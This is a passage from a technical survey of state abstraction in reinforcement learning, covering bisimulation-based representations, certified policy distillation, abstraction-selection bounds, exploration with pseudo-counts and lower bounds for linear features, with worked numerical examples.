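This holds because the reward term is a valid table of dot products. Subtracting it shows that the average next vector is a linear function of the current vector, and that this function lengthens vectors by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\gamma$. Each round of fitting also applies a factor of $\gamma$, so in the long run the error is multiplied by at most $\sqrt\gamma$ per round, which is about 0.95 when $\gamma=0.9$.

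The theorem assumes an exact fit and data that include every action the target policy might take, so it does not cover the case of missing transitions described above. Training can also diverge before it reaches an exact fit, because the targets for $k$ depend on the network's own estimates. Pavse and colleagues argue that this is less likely than divergence of the value estimates, since it requires a pair of problematic transitions instead of one. If 10% of transitions are problematic, both transitions are problematic in only 1% of random pairs.

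They tested the vectors on 13 data sets from simulated control tasks, with 20 trials each, and counted a normalised squared error of 10 or more as divergence.

| Method | Data sets on which it diverged, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Value learning alone | 10 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 12 |
| ROPE, an earlier bisimulation-based method for the same task | 5 |
| DR3, a penalty that is not based on bisimulation | 4 |
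| KROPE | 3 |

DR3 diverged almost as rarely as KROPE but had larger errors on most of the remaining data sets. KROPE's error was 0.5 or more on three of the ten data sets where it stayed stable. The result for Deep Bisimulation for Control shows that using a bisimulation distance is not enough to make value learning stable. The theorem covers only one form of similarity, and it does not bound the value error or the loss of a policy derived from the estimates.

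### Certifying a distilled policy

One way to get a numerical guarantee for a particular network is to replace it with something small enough to check. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy trained by any deep reinforcement learning method. They run it, record its transitions, and train an autoencoder that maps each state to a short binary code. The codes had 9 to 16 bits, allowing 512 to 65,536 latent states. The same training produces a reward model and a transition model on the codes, and a latent policy that imitates the original.

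Discrete codes solve the problem of steepness. If distinct codes are at distance 1 from each other, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is never more than 1. So $K_P$ is at most 1, and $K_P<1/\gamma$ always holds. The latent model is also small enough that the constants can be computed exactly.

Delgrange and colleagues then run the latent policy in the real environment for $T$ steps and average two errors:

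$$\hat L_R=\frac1T\sum_{t}\big|r_t-\bar R(\phi(s_t),a_t)\big|,\qquad \hat L_P=\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big[1-\bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1})\mid\phi(s_t),a_t\big)\Big].$$

The second average is of one minus the probability the model gave to the code that actually came next. After $T\ge\ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps, both averages are within $\varepsilon$ of their long-run values with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the accepted chance of failure. With the paper's settings, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.005$, this takes about 33,400 steps, regardless of how many states the environment has. The two averages can then be used in the bound for average losses to limit the value error of the latent policy.

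This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a run are not independent. Suppose the agent switches between two situations about once in a million steps, and the model's reward prediction is exact in one and wrong by 1 in the other. The long-run average error is 0.5. But in about 97% of runs of 33,400 steps, the agent never switches, so the measured error is 0 or 1. The stated confidence is therefore reliable only if the agent moves through its states quickly compared with the length of the run.

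In the experiments, the reward error stayed low, and the transition error was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. The table gives the guarantees for such errors when $\gamma=0.9$ and the reward error is zero. The paper scales rewards to between $-0.5$ and 0.5, so $K_V$ is at most 5, the value used in the table. The last column is about the probability of reaching a chosen set of states, with later arrivals counting for less.

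| Measured transition error | Limit on the average value error (largest possible: 10) | Limit on the average error in the probability (largest possible: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Both limits on the probability are vacuous at the measured errors, and at an error of 0.2 they are vacuous for every discount factor above about 0.83. The true transition error may be much smaller than the estimate, because the estimate also counts randomness in the transitions as error. If an action leads to two codes with equal probability and the model predicts this perfectly, the true error is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Turning continuous states into codes creates such randomness even in a deterministic environment, because states that share a code can lead to different codes.

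The guarantee applies to the latent policy, not to the original network, and holds on average over the states that the latent policy visits. For two particular states with the same code, the bound again includes the factor $1/\xi(s)+1/\xi(t)$. The guarantee does not bound how far the policy is from optimal. For example, both errors are zero for a policy that earns no reward anywhere if the model predicts exactly that.

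Delgrange and colleagues found that the latent policy eventually matched the original policy's return on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Because the latent policy runs on a finite model, a model checker (a program that computes exact probabilities in such models) can calculate how likely it is to fail. How reliable this calculation is for the real environment depends on the limit on the model's transition error.

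The autoencoder was difficult to train, and on the pole-balancing task it used only two codes unless the replay buffer favoured transitions from rare codes. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaced the training objective, which had minimised substitutes for the reward and transition errors, with one that contains the errors themselves. The new method needed no special replay buffer and distilled policies up to ten times faster. Its latent models were generally more accurate, and some of the distilled policies outperformed the originals.

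### Measuring the vectors where every state is known

In a problem small enough to list every state, researchers can compare the learned vectors with exact quantities instead of relying on samples. One such quantity is the largest bisimulation distance between merged states, which bounds the loss in every state. Computing it requires a full model of the problem, so researchers can use it to test a training method but not to certify a network that learns from images.

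Exact action values take much less computation. Pavse and colleagues computed them for random problems with 8 states and 5 actions (40 state-action pairs), then measured whether pairs with similar vectors also had similar values under the target policy. For KROPE the correlation was almost perfect. For methods not based on bisimulation it was typically around zero or negative, so some of those encoders gave similar vectors to pairs with very different values. Every KROPE run with up to 30 dimensions produced vectors on which value learning converges, but no method did so with 50 dimensions, more than the number of pairs.

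### Starting where training never went

The bounds on average errors hold only for the mix of states on which the errors were measured, and a new distribution of starting states can change that mix. Mustakim and Lehnert study this change in problems where the agent sees only part of the state and merges histories of observations and actions. The abstract problem averages over the histories that the agent meets, so it depends on the starting states. Their bound for a new starting distribution contains the errors in the formula above, measured on the histories the agent visits from the new starting states, plus two terms of the same form for the difference between the abstract problems in training and in use.

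One example is a corridor with a reward at its centre. The agent sees a sign at the start that shows which way to go, then sees nothing until it arrives. In training it starts close to the centre, on either side, and after training it starts further away. An abstraction that remembers only the sign gives an optimal policy at any distance. An agent that uses its whole history soon does no better than chance as the distance grows, because it never saw the longer histories in training. If all the training starts are on one side, even the sign-only abstraction fails, since the agent never learns what the other sign means.

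The bound does not explain the success in this example. Suppose the training starts are two steps from the centre and the later starts are ten steps away. If the abstract problem averages equally over the positions along the way, a correct move reaches the centre with probability 0.5 in training and 0.1 later. With $\gamma=0.9$, this difference alone adds more than 40 to the bound, although no policy can lose more than 10 and this one loses nothing. The correct direction is best under both averages, but the bound depends only on the size of the difference.

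Calculating the bound also requires knowing which states the optimal policy visits in the new task. The bound therefore explains why a policy might fail to transfer but cannot be used to certify a network in advance. Mustakim and Lehnert assume the abstraction is given and do not address how an agent could learn it, which they leave to future work.

The second example is a game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. After each move, the agent learns only whether it has come closer to the goal. Its abstract state is its last four steps. Its policy came from enumerating every short history that can occur from starts within three steps of the goal, not from training a network. With this policy, the agent could find the goal from 50 steps away, and its number of mistakes grew at most linearly with the distance.

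## Choosing how coarse the abstraction should be

The bounds so far describe how much value can be lost by merging states when a planner knows the averaged rewards and transitions. An agent that learns from limited data also benefits from merging, because each sample then counts towards the estimates for a whole group of states.

Suppose there are 100 states, and no action moves the agent from one to another. In 99 of them, action $a$ always gives a reward of 1, while $b$ gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. In the last state, the two actions are swapped. With $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the worse action in a state loses $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$. An agent that keeps the states separate and has $n$ samples of each action in every state picks the action with the higher average reward, choosing at random if they tie. It can pick the worse action only if all $n$ samples of that action gave 1,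 and then it does so half the time. Its average loss is therefore $0.8^n$, which is 0.33 for five samples and 0.11 for ten. An agent that merges all 100 states has 100 times as many samples per action and almost certainly takes $a$ everywhere. It loses 2 only in the last state, an average of 0.02 over all the states. Merging is better up to 17 samples per state and action, and keeping the states separate is better from 18 onwards.

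Pooling helps here because the states mostly agree. In the two-state example it never helps, because no memoryless policy on the merged state has a lower average loss than a coin toss, which needs no data.

### A fixed error and a shrinking one

Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss of an agent that has a fixed data set, computes the average rewards and transitions for each group, and plans as if these were exact. With probability at least $1-p$, the loss in every state is at most

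$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\underbrace{\varepsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|\bar S||A|}{p}}}_{\text{estimation error}}\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the averaged model's largest errors in rewards and transitions, which Ravindran and Barto call $K_r$ and $K_p$. The number of samples for the abstract state-action pair with the fewest is $n$. More data does not change the approximation error, but quadrupling the data halves the estimation error.

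Suppose a problem has 1,000 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.05$, with the samples spread evenly. Suppose also that merging the states into 100 groups causes an approximation error of 0.005, and merging them into 10 groups causes an error of 0.02. The bound on the loss is then as follows.

| Samples in total | 10 groups | 100 groups | No merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6.4 | 9.8 | 31 |
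| 1 billion | 4.8 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 10 billion | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 billion | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.98 |

The bound is lowest for ten groups up to about 450 million samples, for 100 groups from there to about 49 billion, and for the unmerged problem after that. These sample sizes are far larger than a real learner would need. Below 16 million samples all three bounds are vacuous, and even with unlimited data the bound for the two-state example is 5, ten times the actual loss. Jiang and colleagues use the bound in place of the loss to rank abstractions, so the ranking it gives matters more to them than its size.

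### A test for choosing between two abstractions

Using the bound directly requires knowing the approximation errors. Measuring them takes an accurate model of the ground problem, and an agent with enough data to build one would have little need to merge states. Jiang and colleagues avoid modeling the ground problem by comparing two abstractions, the finer of which must split groups of the coarser one.

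1. Build the coarse abstract problem from the data and solve it.
2. Give each fine group the action values of the coarse group it belongs to. Then recompute them from the fine group's own samples, as the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. If the largest change is at least twice the fine abstraction's estimation error (computed with $p/3$ in place of $p$), choose the fine abstraction. Otherwise choose the coarse one.

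A smaller change could be noise, so it does not justify splitting the groups. The test works even when both abstractions are inexact. Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss bound of the chosen abstraction is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$ times the smaller of the two abstractions' bounds, where $c$ is a constant. With $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is at most 21.

The test is cautious because its threshold has to allow for the noisiest possible rewards and next-state values, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the two-state example, the coarse values are 9.75 for both actions, and recomputing them for $x_1$ gives 9.775 for $a$ and 9.725 for $b$, a change of 0.025. With $p=0.05$, the threshold falls to 0.025 only after about two million samples of each action in each state. Until then the agent keeps the states merged and loses 0.25 on average, although the rewards in this example are fixed and one sample of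 each action in each state would show which is better.

For a longer series of abstractions, each a refinement of the one before, the agent starts with the coarsest and compares the abstraction selected so far with the next finer one. The proof holds only for this order.

Evaluating each candidate policy on held-out data would be more direct, but it takes a lot of data over long horizons. Importance sampling, the standard method, can use only the recorded runs in which every action matches the policy under test. If the data came from choosing uniformly at random among four actions, only about one ten-step run in a million matches the policy.

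### Samples from a merged state depend on one another

The bound of Jiang and colleagues assumes that each sample is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An agent that collects its own data while observing only abstract states violates this assumption. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows this with an example that has four states and one action. The abstraction merges states 1 and 2 into $A$ and leaves the other two separate as $B$ and $C$. State 1 leads to $B$ with probability 0.6 and to $C$ with probability 0.4, and state 2 has these probabilities reversed. The agent always returns from $B$ to state 1 and from $C$ to state 2.

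An agent that starts in state 1 moves from $A$ to $B$ the first time with probability 0.6. The second time, the probability is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$, so the two samples do not have the same distribution. They are also not independent, because reaching $B$ puts the agent back in state 1, where $B$ is again the more likely outcome. The chance of reaching $B$ both times is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, while independent samples would give $0.6\times0.52=0.312$.

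The dependence would be much stronger if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent would then have a 0.61 probability of going to $B$ on all of its first 50 visits to $A$, but over a long run it would go to $B$ only half the time. With 50 independent samples and a true probability of one half, such a streak has a chance of about one in a quadrillion, so the confidence calculated by assuming independence would be very high even though the estimate was badly wrong.

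Starre and colleagues restore a guarantee by comparing the observed frequencies with an abstract problem whose weights are the shares of visits that the agent actually made to each ground state. In the extreme case, all the weight is on state 1, where the true chance of reaching $B$ is 0.99, so the estimate is accurate. An accurate estimate of this abstract problem is good enough because the bounds on lost reward hold for any weights. The difference between each outcome and its probability, given the ground state it came from, averages zero whatever happened before. These differences therefore obey Azuma's inequality, a version of the usual concentration inequality that does not need independence.

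The formula for dependent samples requires roughly four times as many samples as the one for independent samples. For 10 abstract states, a total error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 7,900 visits to each abstract state and action, compared with about 2,000 if the samples are independent.

With this inequality, Starre and colleagues prove a guarantee for R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming the highest possible reward for any action it has not yet tried often enough. Suppose merged states differ by at most $\eta_R$ in reward and $\eta_T$ in the chance of reaching any group. If the best policy needs $T$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of its long-run return, R-MAX on the merged states comes within $3g+2\epsilon$ of that policy, where

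$$g=T\eta_R+\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\eta_T\,|\bar S|.$$

The number of steps needed is polynomial in the number of abstract states and does not depend on the number of ground states. With $T=10$, 10 abstract states and both tolerances at 0.001, the penalty $3g$ is 1.4 on a total of at most 10. With $T=100$, the penalty is 149, which exceeds the maximum total of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also requires that the agent can never get permanently stuck in one part of the problem.

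Merging states can mislead an agent even without such streaks. Suppose a group has two states. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 0.5 and $b$ gives 0.6. In the second, they give 0.1 and 0.2. Action $b$ is better in both, but if the agent has tried $a$ mostly in the first state and $b$ mostly in the second, the pooled averages are near 0.5 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, so it picks $a$. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, a survey by Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, reports that an earlier method for merging states during learning therefore combined them only if they had similar numbers of samples for every action.

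The survey treats the whole setting as partially observable, so an agent may need memory to act well. It finds that most methods for selecting an abstraction during learning assume at least one candidate keeps the Markov property. A 2014 analysis dropped that assumption, but it relied on an earlier proof in which researchers have since found an error, and it used an inequality that assumes independent samples.

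### Exploring with merged states

Ali Taïga and colleagues studied an agent that adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to the reward of each action, where $N$ is the number of times it has taken that action in the current state. Counting visits per group makes the bonus fall sooner, since a visit to any member counts for all. If the abstraction limits the value error to $g$, the agent's loss is at most $3g$ except during a limited number of steps. In the altered grid of 300 states merged into three columns, $3g$ is 0.84, and the limit on the number of such steps is 10,000 times smaller than without merging. The proof assumes that the agent interacts with the abstract problem, so the samples are independent. It does not cover an agent that acts in the ground problem and sees only the groups.

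In games with images, almost no screen ever repeats, so exact counts are useless. Some agents use a pseudo-count instead. They train a model that assigns a probability to each observation, and compute

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the observation before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If the model's probabilities are the observed frequencies, $\hat N$ is the true count.

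A model that generalises inflates the pseudo-count. For example, if the model spreads probability evenly over a group of 10 states and the agent has made 50 of its 100 visits to that group, each state in it has a pseudo-count of 96, although the agent has visited the whole group only 50 times. At 99 visits out of 100, the pseudo-count is 9,009. The exploration bonus then vanishes too early. Ali Taïga and colleagues show that counts that are too high are a more serious error than counts that are too low, because low counts only multiply the learning time by a constant, whereas high counts can stop exploration before the agent has found the best action. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.001, and the other gives 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, which is ten times better on average. An agent whose bonus shrinks before it receives the rare reward will settle on the worse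 action. Updating the probability model twice per step corrects the count.

They also tested pseudo-counts on a grid of nine rooms with a reward in the far corner, using five seeds. The probability model treated all cells in a room alike, while the agent still learned values for individual cells. In the first 10,000 steps, this agent collected more reward than one with exact counts, and it was less sensitive to the choice of $\beta$. But the bonus only directed it towards unfamiliar rooms and didn't help it cross a room, so it needed frequent random moves and failed completely with too few. The corrected count made no significant difference here.

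### Merged groups compared with general features

In many deep agents, a final linear layer computes the values from the encoder's vector. Merging states is the special case in which the vector has a 1 at the position for the state's group and 0 everywhere else. Small errors do far less harm in this case than for vectors in general.

For merged groups, the algorithm of Dong and colleagues needs no assumption about the transitions. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $M$ groups of state-action pairs whose optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, its total loss is of order

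$$\sqrt{H^5MK}+\varepsilon HK,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Neither the number of ground states nor the number of actions appears. With $H=10$, $M=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the learning term in the full bound stays above the merging term for about 4.6 billion episodes. After that, only finer groups can lower the bound much.

General features offer no such protection. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) construct a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level and exactly one final state gives a reward of 1. With 30 levels, there are 537 million final states. They give each state a random vector of length 1. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and about 16,000 dimensions are enough to keep the dot product of any two final states' vectors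 within 0.1 of 0. A linear function with the rewarding state's vector as its weights therefore gives that state its correct value of 1 and every other final state a value within 0.1 of the correct 0.

The vectors still don't help the agent find the reward, because they would fit equally well wherever it was. The agent has to try final states one at a time, about 268 million on average, even if it knows the entire tree. Du and colleagues prove that the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of levels if the error is at least of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ for $d$ features. They also prove an exponential lower bound for vectors that determine the best action perfectly, which fits the earlier finding that sharing a best action is not enough for learning.

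Merging states into groups removes this problem. The rewarding state's value differs by 1 from the value of every other final state, so any tolerance below 1 puts it in a group of its own. The grouping then contains the location of the reward, and the agent only has to try two groups.

An agent that accepts a larger loss can avoid the exponential search. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, consider a single choice among very many actions, where a linear function of $d$ features approximates each action's reward to within $\varepsilon$. A learner that tries about $4d\ln\ln d+16$ well-chosen actions and fits a linear function to the results finds an action whose reward is within $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. With 1,000 features, this takes fewer than 7,800 tries and guarantees a loss of at most about $91\,\varepsilon$.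 For some sets of 1,000 features, guaranteeing a loss below $2\varepsilon$ takes at least 18 trillion tries.

The factor of $\sqrt d$ arises because the learner predicts the reward of an untried action from the rewards of the tried ones. With one feature, if the tried action has feature value 0.1 and the untried one has feature value 1, the prediction multiplies both the observed reward and its error by ten. Trying actions with large feature values limits this, but with $d$ features the errors can still add up to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$ even for the best choice of actions. When actions are merged into groups, the prediction for an action is the reward observed in its group, so the error is not multiplied. By a measure that Lattimore and colleagues define for any set of features, trying one action per group is enough to bring every prediction to within about $3\varepsilon$, however many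 groups there are.

The same amplification appears in sequential problems. If the features fit the Q-values of every policy to within $\varepsilon$, and the agent can draw samples from any state and action, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a policy whose loss is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In supervised learning, $\varepsilon$ is not multiplied by $\sqrt d$, because the error is averaged over data like the training data. An agent looking for the best action has to rely on its predictions for actions it has never tried, so its error may be amplified even if the training loss on its replay buffer is low.

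Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reconcile the pessimistic and optimistic results. Many features can reach a moderate error by chance, without any information about the rewards, but a few features with a very small error must be informative. The difficulty of learning therefore depends on $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $d$ is the number of features. The exponential lower bound applies when this quantity exceeds $\sqrt{8\ln k}$, for $k$ actions. When it is below 0.01, a learner can quickly find an action within 0.25 of the best. The 50-dimensional vectors of Deep Bisimulation for Control would need an error of at most 0.0014 to meet this condition. Van Roy and Dong chose 0.01 for simplicity, and efficient learning is possible somewhat above it.

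Trained encoders may still work, because training on rewards and values gives their vectors information that random vectors lack. But a small error in the fit does not guarantee efficient learning unless it is small relative to the number of dimensions.

### Finding the fewest groups

By Even-Dar and Mansour's result, finding the fewest groups under a tolerance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

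Under the optimal-Q criterion, finding the fewest groups becomes hard once there are two actions. With one action, each state is a point on a line, and an agent can find the fewest groups by starting at the lowest value, grouping everything within $\varepsilon$ of it, and repeating from the next value left over. With two actions, each state is a point in a plane, and the agent must cover all the points with as few squares of side $\varepsilon$ as possible, which is already NP-hard.

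The task is easy if we accept more groups than necessary. The survey notes that transitive abstractions, such as Abel's sorting of Q-values into intervals, can be computed efficiently. If the intervals have width $\varepsilon$, any group in the best solution spans at most two intervals per action. Sorting therefore produces at most $2^{|A|}$ times the smallest number of groups. With four actions the limit is 16 times, though the actual number is usually much lower. In practice, finding the Q-values is harder than grouping the states.

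### Refining the abstraction during learning

Instead of choosing one level of detail in advance, an agent can start coarse and refine as it goes. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for when to do so: refine as soon as the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error. For an abstraction that represents each group by one of its members, the rule rests on the bound

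$$|V^*(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(E_{\text{learn}}+E_{\text{abs}}\big).$$

$E_{\text{learn}}$ is the most that any abstract value would change in one more round of planning. $E_{\text{abs}}$ is the largest distance between a state and its group's representative. As in lax bisimulation, this distance compares each action to its closest match in the other state.

Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$, $E_{\text{abs}}=0.05$ and all values start at zero. The learning error is then at most 1, and each round of planning shrinks it by at least a tenth. After 29 rounds it is below 0.05, and the bound is 0.97. Another 29 rounds would lower the bound only to 0.52, and further planning cannot lower it below 0.5, so refining the abstraction at this point is a better use of computation.

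The bound limits the value error but not a policy's loss. In the two-state example, the lax distance is 0 and the abstract value converges to the correct 10, but the agent must still translate the action names to get that return.

Rosas varies the level of detail smoothly by assigning states and actions to abstract ones with probabilities. The assignment minimises the information that the abstract states and actions keep about the original ones, plus $\beta$ times the average distance between each state-action pair and its representative. Raising $\beta$ makes the abstraction finer. The algorithm compares the learning error with this average distance, but the theorem needs the largest distance. Rosas gives conditions under which the average controls the worst case.

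The experiments used problems small enough for tabular methods. The next table gives the size of each abstraction as a share of all state-action pairs. For the adaptive method, this is an effective size, calculated from the information kept when the policy first became optimal.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
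| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the environments. The adaptive method could discard more because an optimal policy does not require exact values. It compressed mainly states in Four Rooms and mainly actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places. In Taxi, the coarsest abstractions lost too much, and performance improved only at fairly fine ones. The comparison somewhat favors the method, since finding the first optimal point requires knowing the optimal return.

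In another test, an agent kept a ring of two to seven computers running by rebooting one at a time. It needed a smaller share of the information to reach 99% of the full return in larger rings.

Rosas has not shown that the rule works with deep networks. For future work, Rosas suggests that errors on sampled transitions could replace the learning error, and a sample-based metric or the DeepMDP losses the abstraction error. In the tabular problems, the agent also has to compute distances between state-action pairs, which can take far more computation than solving the problem directly.

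Limited data would create another difficulty, because the bound has no term for the estimation error described by Jiang and colleagues. An agent that plans to convergence on a small data set has zero learning error with respect to its own estimates, however wrong they are. Under the rule, it would then refine the abstraction despite having too few samples to support finer groups.
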